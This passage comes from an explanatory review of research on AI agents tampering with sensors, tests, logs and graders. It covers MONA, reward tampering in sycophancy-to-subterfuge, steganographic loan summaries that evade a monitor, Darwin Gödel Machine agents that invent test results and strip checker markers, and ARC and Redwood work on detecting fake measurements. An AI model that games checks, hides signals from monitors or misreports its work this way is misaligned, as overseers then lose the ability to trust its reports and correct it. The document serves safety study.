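| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows are weaker confirmation than the word "reproduction" suggests, because Heath took them from the original team's released data and didn't retrain the agents. Heath did rerun a simpler version of the experiment that calculates the best actions directly.

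The third row comes from new training. One classifier estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it was part of camera-blocking, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. This agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything is unlikely to carry out a multi-step plan, so the absence of blocking doesn't show that learned approval is safe. The classifiers also had to learn what camera-blocking looks like, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise the trick.

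Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval. When the errors were large, an agent that looked only one step ahead often failed at the task. It did better when it could plan a few steps further, but agents that planned too far again blocked the camera. Even with poor approval, a range of planning lengths worked, and that range extended to longer plans when the agent needed several boxes to block the view. Designers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps the easiest form of tampering takes, so they would have to guess where the range ends.

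In another test, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA training removed this behavior, at least in the best of three runs. The agent was already tampering before this training, so the result can't be explained by a failure to discover how.

### Language models and their graders

Language models rarely have cameras they could cover, but they often have access to the tests and files that people use to judge their work. A test suite shows people whether a program is working, much as a camera shows them how plants are doing.

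Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) is an early study of whether small forms of cheating lead to larger ones. Researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating. In the first, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. Finally, the researchers gave the model access to a version of its own code, including the part that calculated its reward, but didn't train it in that setting.

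The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and hid the change in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to change its reward in 100,000 trials, so its true rate is probably below 0.003%. Training the first model not to flatter users greatly reduced the tampering but didn't end it, and standard harmlessness training had no significant effect.

The researchers deliberately rewarded the smaller forms of cheating. They also told the model it was in training and gave it a private place to plan. Their result shows that cheating can spread to a setting where nobody taught it, but the 0.14% isn't an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

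Farquhar and colleagues got a similar result in 2025 without teaching a model to cheat first. A version of Google's Gemini wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the first model had learned to write tests that were correct but almost useless. For a problem about sorting a list, all ten tests used the same already sorted list, and the program returned its input unchanged.

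The model's measured reward was high, but better tests that it hadn't seen showed that its programs were bad. A model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs and more varied tests. For a problem about capitalising words, it tested whole sentences and single letters, while the ordinary model at the same stage tested only single words or an empty string. This experiment is unusual because the agent could make its measuring instrument better as well as worse.

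Parts of the set-up encouraged the trick. The researchers deliberately left coverage out of the score, and a small penalty for long programs favored one-line answers. They also told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

In a second experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, and then decide on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing similar finances more harshly for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and the monitor rarely detected this.

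The monitor failed to catch the signal, but it probably didn't teach the model to hide the information. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the model gained reward for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before training.

MONA prevented the signalling as long as the approval didn't depend on results. The signalling returned when the approval was based on the decision a fixed copy of the model would make from the summary, because summaries that steered the copy towards the right answer got better ratings. An overseer who judges a new camera by the results that follow makes the same mistake of tying approval to results.

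By 2025, people were finding such behaviour in the most capable models without setting up special experiments. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that recent models sometimes changed tests or scoring code to score better on its tasks. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that most of the recent cases of models gaming their rewards were discovered only after the fact, in systems that outsiders can't retrain. These cases are more realistic than experiments that plant an opportunity to cheat, but it is hard to tell from them which part of the training was responsible.

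Çağatan and Zhao gave the 2017 grid worlds to language models as text. The prompts showed the grid and the available moves but didn't explain the task or the reward. In the tomato garden, GPT-5-mini collected a visible reward of 13.26 but scored only 3.41 on the hidden measure. GPT-4.1-mini had a visible reward of 10.72 and a hidden score of 3.64, while one version of Qwen3 scored 5.01 on both.

Çağatan and Zhao say the gaps are consistent with models exploiting the bucket, but the evidence that the models did so on purpose is weak. A model that stayed in the bucket would have collected about 55, so these models can't have spent most of their time there, and they may have wandered onto the square without knowing what it did. Good behaviour can also be accidental. In another grid world, a version of Qwen3 appeared to accept being switched off, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken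 the switch for an object to collect.

They also trained smaller models by reward, although not in the tomato garden. In one world, the visible measure penalises a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, and the agent can see whether one is. The hidden measure penalises it every time. After training, the largest model scored about 40 on the visible measure and 25 on the hidden one. Before training, the models had scored poorly on both, with no comparable gap. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the use of the shortcut but didn't prevent it. The models could already find their way to a goal, so they discovered the shortcut early and had little reason to try anything else.

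### Planted opportunities and small worlds

In most of these experiments, the builders supplied the means of tampering. They put the bucket in the garden, made the blocks movable and left the reward code open to editing. The results show that ordinary training doesn't stop an agent from using such an opportunity, but not how common these opportunities are in real greenhouses or offices. The gripper is a better example of an agent finding its own opportunity, since nobody intended the camera angle to provide one. The agent that moved the blocks little by little also did something its builders hadn't planned, since they had added the detector to stop it.

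Leike and colleagues describe their grid worlds as minimal safety checks. An algorithm that fails in a simple world is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is safe. According to Kumar and colleagues, an agent is more likely to tamper if the feedback passes through things it has to handle anyway, if the effects of tampering last, or if a single action can have a large effect. A greenhouse arm that waters plants beside the camera meets the first condition, and a permanent change to the alarm software meets the second.

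Tampering that takes a single step is a particular problem for software agents. Blocking the camera in Camera Dropbox takes several moves, so MONA's short-sighted training prevents it. A language model might be able to disable a test or empty a log with one command. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, which MONA can't prevent because it takes only one step.

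The small worlds also leave out most of what makes it hard to decide when an agent may modify its sensors. The garden has no dirty lens to clean, and in the apple room the agent can only make the blocks less accurate. An agent that never touches its sensors would have a perfect safety record in both.

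## Whether tampering can be recognised

Every test so far depends on telling a genuine reading from a fake one. The overseer has to do this to judge a new camera, and an agent that cares about plants needs a model that separates healthy plants from pictures of them. A good fake gives the same reading as the real thing, so nobody can tell them apart from the reading alone. But an agent that planned the fake, or predicted its effect, may have information about it that the overseer lacks.

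### The guarded vault

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organisation, explained the problem with a story. An AI guards a diamond in a vault, using machinery too complicated for the owners to follow. A model predicts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and the owners pick a sequence that ends with the diamond in view. In one such sequence, a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video looks the same as it would if the diamond were still there.

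To predict that video, the model has probably represented the theft somewhere in its calculations. ARC calls the task of getting a model to report such facts "eliciting latent knowledge". The owners could train it to answer questions, using examples where they know the answer, but two very different ways of answering would get every example right:

- A direct translator reports what the model has worked out about the diamond.
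- A human simulator works out what a person watching the cameras would believe, and reports that.

These give different answers only when the cameras fool people, and people can't label those cases correctly. Adding more examples that people can label correctly doesn't help, just as photographs of healthy plants couldn't show whether the greenhouse agent's goal was about the plants or the pictures.

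One proposed remedy is to install extra cameras or microphones whose readings the model never has to predict. The owners check these before labelling each example, so they sometimes catch a fake that the ordinary cameras missed. A human simulator that considers only the ordinary cameras gets those examples wrong, so training should favour the direct translator.

A better human simulator defeats this remedy by predicting the readings of all the sensors and answering with what a person who saw them all would believe. This may take little extra computation. The model may detect the new sensors or infer their positions from its owners' past behaviour, and it needn't be exactly right because it can allow for any sensor that might be there. Its answers then match every label again but are still wrong when a fake fools all the sensors. The owners could try to hide the extra sensors, but it is hard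 to teach a model much about people without also teaching it that they can build sensors such as microphones.

The owners might instead ask a second AI to design an experiment that exposes any tampering. But that AI could tamper with the vault and present the result as evidence of earlier tampering. Accepting only short experiments would help if exposing an old fake took fewer steps than making a new one, but a thorough fake may take longer to expose than a crude new one takes to make.

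### Same output, different mechanism

ARC has therefore looked for the difference in how the model reaches its prediction. The model normally predicts a coherent video because the cameras record a coherent world, but after tampering it does so because somebody designed the fake to look coherent. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to flag when a model produces a familiar output in an unfamiliar way, without requiring a full explanation of either process.

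ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers whether tampering can always be recognised, and uses prime numbers as a hard case. The Fermat test for whether a number n is prime picks a random smaller number a, raises it to the power n and divides the result by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. For example, 2 to the power 7 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, so 7 passes. But 2 to the power 15 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, so 15 fails.

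Every prime passes the test, but so does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, for every value of a. It passes because 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a prime factor of 561. Mathematicians call such numbers Carmichael numbers. Only seven of them are below 10,000, compared with 1,229 primes, so someone who tests random numbers will rarely meet one.

Adding a condition to a search can exclude the genuine results and leave only fakes. If a computer searches for a multiple of 3 above 3 that passes the Fermat primality test for every base a, it can only return a Carmichael number, because no prime meets the condition. Similarly, an agent that looks for a plan to keep the greenhouse camera quiet without using any water will find little except fakes.

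In this example, a better test exists. The Rabin–Miller test also checks smaller powers. When n is 561 and a is 2, the power 280 leaves a remainder of 1 and the power 140 leaves a remainder of 67. So 67 squared leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, this could happen only with a remainder of 1 or 560, so 561 isn't prime. ARC has found no function where two clearly distinct mechanisms give the same output and there is no known efficient way to tell which one produced it. It would also be odd for a hidden structure to affect a program's behaviour without leaving any detectable sign.

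There are good reasons to doubt this claim, though. It would have to hold for every possible program, so the lack of a counterexample is weak evidence, especially when nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely. Some programs also depend on a structure without making it explicit, as when a primality test shows that a number has factors without finding them. And training might find the equivalent of the Fermat test but not of Rabin–Miller. People had the first but not the second until the 1970s, and nobody knows an automatic way to turn the weaker test into the stronger one.

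ARC's rough guess is a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If the claim is false, the problem extends beyond anomaly detection, because rewarding a model for honest answers can't teach it a distinction that no efficient program can make, and studying its internals wouldn't reveal one either. The model itself might not distinguish between predicting a diamond and predicting a picture of one.

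### Four sets of fake measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, presents four text datasets for testing whether tampering can be detected. Each example comes with several yes-or-no measurements of the same fact.

| Dataset | What the model reads | Measurements | The fact |
|---|---|---|---|
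| Diamond in a vault | A program in which a protector and a robber act on a vault | The vault's greatest shine and hardness, and its printed contents | The diamond is still there |
| Generated stories | A story about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | The money is really there |
| Text properties | A text and rules for revising it | Whether the revised text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | The condition for the last rule holds |
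| Function correctness | A program, its purpose and its tests | Whether each test passes | The program is correct |

In one diamond example, the robber swaps the diamond for a rock that is just as hard. The protector has already replaced the code that reports the vault's shine and the code that prints its contents. All three measurements (hardness, shine and contents) now wrongly indicate a diamond, which makes the example a "fake positive". In a "real positive", the measurements are the same but the diamond is there.

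Each dataset has a trusted part, with simple examples in which the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, in which some measurements are fake. The diamond training data has 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted examples, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives. The measurements disagree in another 15%, and in the rest they all correctly show that the diamond is gone.

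The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then tried to turn it into a detector without using the true answers for the untrusted examples. Most of their methods train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input:

- Probing for evidence of tampering trains the probe to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree. The idea is that failed tampering often leaves such disagreements, and successful tampering may look similar inside the model.
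- Dirtiness probing separates trusted positives from untrusted positives, in the hope that fakes look stranger than unfamiliar but honest cases.
- Probing after concept erasure first removes the information about whether all the measurements are positive, and then trains a probe on the trusted examples. Whatever the probe learns can't simply be that the measurements look good.
- Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the whole model. On untrusted examples with all-positive measurements, it trains the individual predictions but not the overall verdict, so that the verdict doesn't come to depend on signs of tampering.

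The score is the probability that the detector rates a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. All four methods beat simple retraining on the diamond data. Probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93 and dirtiness probing scored 0.91 in an analysis of how to set a threshold. Exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.89 in another comparison.

A detector with a score of 0.93 can still raise many false alarms. If the ratings for real and fake positives follow bell curves of equal width, it must wrongly flag about 33% of the real positives to catch 95% of the fakes.

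The other datasets were harder. On the stories, the three probing methods beat the baselines, but exclusion fine-tuning did badly, and some of the simplest methods rated fakes above real positives. On text properties, only two methods, probing for evidence of tampering and dirtiness probing, beat both chance and the baselines. On function correctness, no method beat simple retraining.

Roger and colleagues suggest that this is partly because failed tampering leaves no clear evidence in the last two datasets. A wrong program often passes some tests and fails others without any tampering. The greenhouse has the same problem. If the agent compares the present camera with a soil probe that is wrong 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, the two will disagree about 17% of the plants even without tampering, so a disagreement there is much weaker evidence of failed tampering.

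Clues to attempted tampering don't show whether an agent faked the readings or protected accurate sensors from someone else. The detectors were also tested on fixed datasets, with nobody trying to evade them. As the apple room showed, an agent that trains against a detector may learn to tamper in ways the detector misses.

### Later work on the same data

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) returned to the diamonds and stories in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. They found that probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories, compared with the 0.95 and 0.86 they give for 2023. Under the same assumption about bell curves, a detector with a score of 0.985 would wrongly flag only about 8% of real positives when set to catch 95% of the fakes.

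The method hadn't changed. Daniels and colleagues suspect that small differences in the starting model explain the improvement, and they warn against comparing the two sets of results directly. If they are right, a detector's score depends considerably on training details that its designers don't control.

Their own method, ACE, doesn't use the untrusted measurements at all. It trains two classifiers that must both give the right answer on the trusted examples. It then trains them to disagree more confidently on the untrusted examples where they already disagree most. One classifier should end up following the measurements and the other the truth. Since a fake always makes the measurements look better than the truth, ACE trains the classifiers to disagree only in that direction, which also shows which one to trust.

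ACE scored within one percentage point of the best method on the diamonds but did worse than that method on the stories. It could be useful against a capable agent that never leaves a failed fake behind. ACE needs a reasonable guess at how often its two classifiers should disagree, and the classifiers can also learn to disagree about an unrelated feature of the data.

### Anomalies inside the model

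EleutherAI, a research group, also tested anomaly detection on language models it had trained to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to use an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". A simple detector distinguished the two kinds of behaviour with an average score of 0.95.

The names may have made detection too easy, since a detector could just check whether the prompt mentioned Alice. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names of each kind. They built detectors from easy questions with a few of the Alice-like names, then tested them on difficult questions with different names. Detection became worse on most of the tasks they compared, often by a lot.

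One standard detector measures how far a model's internal activity is from its average on trusted examples, after allowing for normal variation. It averaged 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model. On arithmetic, the best detectors scored close to 1. On judging whether a text was positive or negative, the best scored 0.76 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama, even though both models had learned the unusual behaviour. Some other low scores for Llama are less informative, because in those cases it hadn't learned to behave differently, so there was nothing to detect.

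Johnston and colleagues trained a probe to recognise common misconceptions, but it averaged only 0.64 on Mistral. The earlier probe they modelled it on had worked much better on models trained to deceive. They also found that most detectors based on internal activity succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, so an overseer who ran several would have far fewer independent checks than detectors.

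The best recent results come from a different approach. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, slightly change the model's parameters at random, many times over. After each change, they measure how well the model still does on trusted examples and how strongly it still supports its original answer to the suspicious input. If the same mechanism produces both, they should get better and worse together. The basic score is

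average over trusted z of Corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

Here x is the suspicious input, ŷ is the model's original answer, and w is the changed parameters. The loss ℓ measures how badly the changed model does. A low correlation suggests the answer came from an unusual mechanism.

Keenan and colleagues mainly tested backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and can set off with a trigger such as a particular phrase. The method scored at least 0.98 on the types of language-model backdoor they tried. It worked even when the attacker had disguised the model's internal activity, which can defeat detectors that rely on it.

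This is encouraging, but backdoors may be easier to detect than fake readings. An attacker tries to add a backdoor without affecting the model's ordinary work, so the backdoor's mechanism may share little with the ordinary ones. A greenhouse model, by contrast, might use much the same understanding of light and lenses to predict the view of a plant and of a photograph. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that anomaly detection first needs a reliable way to divide a network into mechanisms. Current methods show which features are active, but not which mechanisms.

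### Whether an agent can trust its own memory

The agent relies on stored readings that someone could have changed, so it may not know better than the overseer what has happened to its perception pipeline. Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), ask whether even an agent with unlimited computing power could detect such changes.

In this model, the agent's memory is part of the world. At each step the world returns a complete memory, which may not match what happened. A true memory grows by one action and one observation per step, and its earlier entries never change.

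The agent can make one useful check. If it chooses its actions by a fixed rule π, it can apply the rule to the observations in its memory and see whether it would have taken the recorded actions. If

recorded actions ≠ π(recorded observations)

the memory is a forgery. For example, a greenhouse agent that always waters after an alarm might find a record of an alarm with no watering. It can be certain that someone changed the record.

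Passing the check proves much less. Orseau and Ring prove that a world can keep altering the memory forever while the memory still passes. The world lets the agent act normally for some steps, then deletes the second half of the new entries and changes the last remaining observation. The recorded actions are still the ones the agent would have taken, because they all came before the changed observation. If the world does this every ten steps, after 1,000 steps it has altered the memory 100 times and the agent remembers only 500 steps.

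An agent with a reliable clock would notice the missing time. Orseau and Ring therefore consider forged memories of the right length, although here they give arguments instead of full proofs. Agents that seek reward or accurate predictions can settle into predictable behaviour. The world can then calculate what they would have done in an invented past and write a memory to match. It can switch between two such pasts at every step, and the agents will never find an inconsistency.

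The knowledge-seeking agent, which did best with the delusion box, seems to do best here too. If a world could always predict the agent's actions, it could hide some fact that only an unexpected action would reveal. But this agent eventually learns everything it can about its world, so Orseau and Ring conclude that its actions must be unpredictable and that a world can fool it only a finite number of times. They acknowledge a gap in the argument, since a world might be able to turn a true memory into a false one without predicting anything.

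Encrypting the memory doesn't solve the problem in general. The agent must be able to write to its memory to encrypt it, and an environment that controls the memory can prevent this.

### What a self-certificate is worth

If the overseer asks the greenhouse agent to certify that nobody has tampered with its pipeline, even an honest agent can only check its records for consistency. The overseer should take any inconsistency seriously. A certificate based on finding none is less reliable the better a forger could have predicted the agent.

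Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone has forged the memory. If a forged memory would pass the agent's check only one time in ten, a pass lowers the chance of forgery to about 0.2%. If the forger knows the agent's rule and can make a forgery that always passes, the chance stays at 2%. An agent that does the same thing in the same situation is easy to supervise, but its memory is also easy to forge.

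Tampering is harder to recognise if the agent may have changed its own code. Orseau and Ring point out that the agent could no longer check its past actions, since an earlier version might have chosen differently. They also leave open how an agent that acts partly at random could check its history. The overseer could help in both cases by keeping dated records of the agent's code and random choices where the agent can't edit them.

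If the agent did the tampering itself, its certificate is weak evidence, because the agent may report only what will satisfy the overseer, as a human simulator does. The certificate is more useful if it lists facts that someone else can check, such as the time of each change, the parser version and the location of the raw images.

### Several sensors at once

Using several sensors makes readings harder to fake. If a greenhouse has a camera, a soil probe, a set of scales and a water meter, an agent has to fake readings from all four that agree with each other. Suppose it can fake each one without leaving a trace 10% of the time, and that faking one doesn't make it more likely to succeed with another. It will then fake all four without a trace only once in 10,000 attempts on average.

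ARC takes seriously the idea that overseers could install many redundant sensors, ask experts and other AI systems to attack them, and learn how they fail. Overseers could then reject any plan whose sensor record looked even slightly odd, so they wouldn't need to detect every fake with certainty. They could also watch for attempts by the agent to get a person or another program to do the tampering.

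But the calculation holds only if the sensors are separate all the way to the overseer. If all four send their readings to one log, and the agent can secretly rewrite the log once in 100 attempts, its chance of success is about 100 times the calculated figure. Adding a fifth sensor would hardly lower that chance, but sending one reading by another route would lower it a great deal. In the most extreme version of the problem, raised by ARC, a reading is whatever ends up in a data centre, so a system that took control of the data centre could rewrite every reading.

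Ordinary sensor errors also weaken the protection. If each of the four sensors is wrong about 5% of plants, they will disagree on about 19% of plants. An overseer who can't investigate that many might ignore cases where only one sensor disagrees with the rest. The agent then has to fool only three sensors, and its chance of success rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 37 in 10,000.

For a greenhouse, this may still be enough. If faking several separate readings takes more effort than watering the dry plants, an agent trying to get good readings has reason to water them. But faking the readings can become easier as agents become more capable, which would weaken this protection. ARC is uneasy about a world in which the most capable systems would all gain by tampering and only strong sensors prevented it.

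## Agents that rewrite their own tools, logs and data pipelines

A software agent can alter what it perceives much more easily than a robot can, because almost all of its perception pipeline is code and text, and writing code is often its main job. Some agents are now assigned to improve their own code, so they routinely change their instruments, and most of the changes help.

### What a software agent perceives

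Most of these agents rely on a language model, which reads and writes text but can't open a file or run a program by itself. A surrounding program, called the harness, does both. When the model outputs a request for a file, the harness fetches the contents and adds them to the text the model reads next.

Everything the model learns about its current task comes through the harness. It reads code through a file viewer, finds matching lines with a search tool, and judges from test output whether a program works. In longer projects, it also depends on logs of its earlier actions, memories that the harness retrieves because they look relevant, and summaries of a history too long to reread.

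An agent's tools, logs and data pipelines can all mislead it by accident. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-modifying agent that operated virtual computers. When one of the computers restarted, it got a new network address, but the agent kept using the old one and could end up working on the wrong computer. In other tests, the lessons in the agent's memory went out of date, and the agent sometimes retrieved lessons about the wrong subject.

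The planner, the scoring program and the overseer may all read the same log, so an edit that helps one of them can easily mislead another.

### A better file viewer

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite is useful before making it, while this system makes the change and then tests it. It begins with an archive containing a single agent and repeats four steps:

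1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that have high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

The language model never changes, and the agents can't edit the program that runs these steps. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, while the first agent had solved 20%.

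The first agent could only view or overwrite an entire file. One of its descendants could view a chosen range of lines and replace a particular piece of text. If the text to be replaced was missing or appeared more than once, the tool returned an error, so the agent learned that it had misremembered the file.

This is an ordinary upgrade. It passes the information test because the agent can still request the whole file, and so can reproduce anything the old viewer would have shown. The agent also no longer has to read thousands of lines to find the forty it needs. It might now miss a warning further down the file because it never requests that part, but it can still view that part. The improvement from 20% to 50% came from many edits together, including one that let the agent make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

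### Test results that never happened

Zhang and colleagues noticed that the model they used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without making the call. This happened when its input contained a long history of tool calls. In one case it ran no tests but reported that six had passed in 0.001 seconds, and explained that they were so fast because they only simulated the program.

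*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, reports that the invented log became part of the agent's context. The agent later took this log, a sensor reading it had written itself, as evidence that its code had passed its tests.

The researchers tried to use the self-improvement process to fix this. They ran it for 150 rounds and tested each agent on three SWE-bench tasks, since an agent that invented tool use in one task would probably do so in others. On each task, an agent could get up to 1 point for avoiding invented tool use and, if it invented nothing, up to 1 more for using tools every time it called the model. Its final score was the average over the three tasks.

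To detect invented tool runs, the researchers had the harness put markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. A model that imitated its earlier tool calls would copy the markers too. Only the harness was supposed to write them, so a marker in the model's own text meant it had invented a run. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the checking code from them.

The first edits in agent 96's lineage improved the log of tool calls, which made invented tool results easier to detect. Later edits tried remedies such as deleting a claimed tool result from the model's text if no tool had run. Agent 96 scored 1.67, the score an agent would get with full marks on two tasks and 1 point on the third.

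Deleting the invented result protects the planner from a false reading, but it also removes evidence that an overseer could use to count how often the model invents results. It would be safer to hide the text from the planner and keep the original in a separate log.

Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but the model could still invent tool results. The agent had replaced the markers that the checker looked for with a record of each tool's name, input and result. The code comment for this change read "structured format instead of text markers". The researchers discovered the change by reading the saved history of code changes. They also found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the checking code, though they give no figures for the difference.

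The comment reads like a note about routine tidying, and it may have been one. An edit that disables the checker can spread without any intention to deceive, because the process produces many edits and favours high-scoring agents as parents. The edit gets the same advantage whether it was accidental or deliberate. Hiding the checking code makes deliberate cheating harder, but an edit that disables the checker by accident would still be rewarded with a higher score.

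### Judging the two edits in advance

If an overseer had applied the five tests to the improved logging and the removal of the markers before anyone knew the scores, they would have supported a quite different decision on each.

The view that good goals are enough would have helped least. The same language model made both edits, with the same assignment, to stop inventing tool use. An agent that sincerely wanted to do this would improve the log, but it might also remove the markers if it didn't understand what they were for. An overseer who judged the edits only by the agent's goals would have had no way to choose between them, and would have allowed both if it trusted those goals.

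A causal influence diagram would have shown the same path for each:

edit → log → checker → score

The diagram therefore shows a warning for both, and only the intended range distinguishes them. The researchers had said that the markers must stay, so removing them was clearly tampering. This was clear only because someone had thought about the markers in advance.

Surprisingly, Agent 114's change passes the information test, because the new record still contained the name, input and result of every real tool call. A simple program could have put the markers back, and anyone could have found the model's inventions by comparing its claims with the record. Nobody could recreate what the model would have written if it had still been copying markers, but the log of real calls was intact. As with the alarm wired backwards, the information survived, but the program that read it hadn't been updated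 to match the change. The improved logging passes more easily, if it only adds entries.

The neutrality test would have caught the problem. The checker treats a lack of markers as a lack of inventions, so removing them makes a favourable result more likely whatever the model does. Better logging might shift the result the other way by exposing more inventions. Disclosure wouldn't have been enough, because although the code comment openly described the new format, the checker was a program that nobody had updated.

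Requiring approval would have stopped the change only if the overseer had looked at the right evidence. An overseer who relied on the score would have chosen agent 114 over every other agent. A better check would test the checker on sessions where a record kept outside the agent's code showed which tools had run. With the markers gone, the checker would miss every invented call in those sessions. Reading the code change alongside the instructions would also have been enough to reject it.

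### Harmless memories

An agent can change what it perceives without editing any code. Many agents save lessons from earlier tasks and retrieve them for similar ones. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects safety. Agents built on seven models collected experience only from harmless tasks, such as navigating websites, and then received harmful requests. The models stayed the same, and the harness retrieved three stored lessons at each step.

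The table shows the percentage of harmful web requests that five of the agents carried out. The last column shows the results when extra instructions of the same length replaced the lessons, to check whether a longer prompt could explain the change.

| Model | Before gathering experience | After | Longer prompt, no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
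| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The lessons made every agent less safe, while the longer prompt made little difference. In a version where the memory stayed fixed after the harmless tasks, all seven agents got worse on all three safety benchmarks. Retrieving more lessons increased the effect, which showed no sign of fading in runs of more than 800 steps. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the numbers may not hold for newer ones.

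Zhao and colleagues trace the problem to the content of the lessons, which explained how to complete a task but never when to refuse one. Each lesson was harmless and could be accurate, so checking the memories one at a time would not have revealed the problem. Together they were still a biased sample, because they came only from tasks where going ahead was the right choice. Salow's reader of one-sided books takes into account how they chose the books, but these agents apparently did not account for how their memories were selected. When the researchers added memories of refusals, the agents became safer but also refused more harmless requests.

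Stored changes can also gain authority over time. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey based on 683 papers, describes how an observation can become evidence, then an instruction, then a rule for future work, and finally a permission to use a tool. A greenhouse agent might note that the camera gave a false alarm about plant 7 in row 3. It might later summarize this as alarms from row 3 being unreliable, and a later parser might drop them. If each step relies on the previous one without checking it, people may forget that the rule is based on a false alarm about a single plant.

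This makes mistakes hard to undo. Chen and colleagues point out that a repair has to reach every place where the bad influence might return, while a single success is enough to show that an attack works. They found little research on whether repairs reach later changes that were built on the original one. For example, deleting the note about plant 7 wouldn't restore the alarms that the new parser drops.

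An attack on an agent that updates itself can have effects that persist across sessions, unlike an attack on an agent that forgets everything between them. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source self-updating agent, and all 40 left lasting changes. They also warn that if an agent can edit every part of itself, including its safety checks, there is nothing fixed to compare it with.

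### Keeping evaluators and logs out of reach

Developers often store an agent's tests, grading scripts and logs in the same folder as its work because this is easier to set up. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) lists this among five recurring failures in self-improving systems, since the agent can raise its score by rewriting the grader. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) adds that later versions inherit the altered parts, so one act of tampering can affect all of them.

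Several systems from 2026 strictly separate what an agent can edit from what it can only read. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent can edit tools, instructions and long-term memory, but it can only read the grading program, the program that records its runs, the past records and the model's settings. A second agent summarises the records, which run to millions of tokens, and the editing agent can check the summaries against the originals. These limits still left room for substantial improvement. After ten rounds, the share of tasks solved on the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%.

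For every edit, the editing agent also had to name the tasks it expected to fix and those it might break, and the system compared these predictions with the next round's results. The agent predicted 51.4% of the tasks that improved, compared with 10.6% for random guessing. But it predicted only 11.1% of the tasks that got worse, compared with 5.4% for guessing. An overseer who asks an agent what a change might damage should therefore expect a very incomplete answer, even if the agent is trying to help.

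Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, went further. Their agents write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The agents can rewrite their tools and working methods, but a protected program does the scoring and takes several precautions:

- It ignores the agent's own report of success and checks the proof again.
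- It rejects proofs that contain a placeholder for a missing step.
- It rejects extra commands that could replace the theorem with a different one.
- It runs the agent's code separately, on a copy of the files.
- It reverses or rejects any change to the protected files and records the attempt.

After 15 generations, the best agent solved 45.1% of a set of problems that the process had never used, compared with 12.7% for the first agent.

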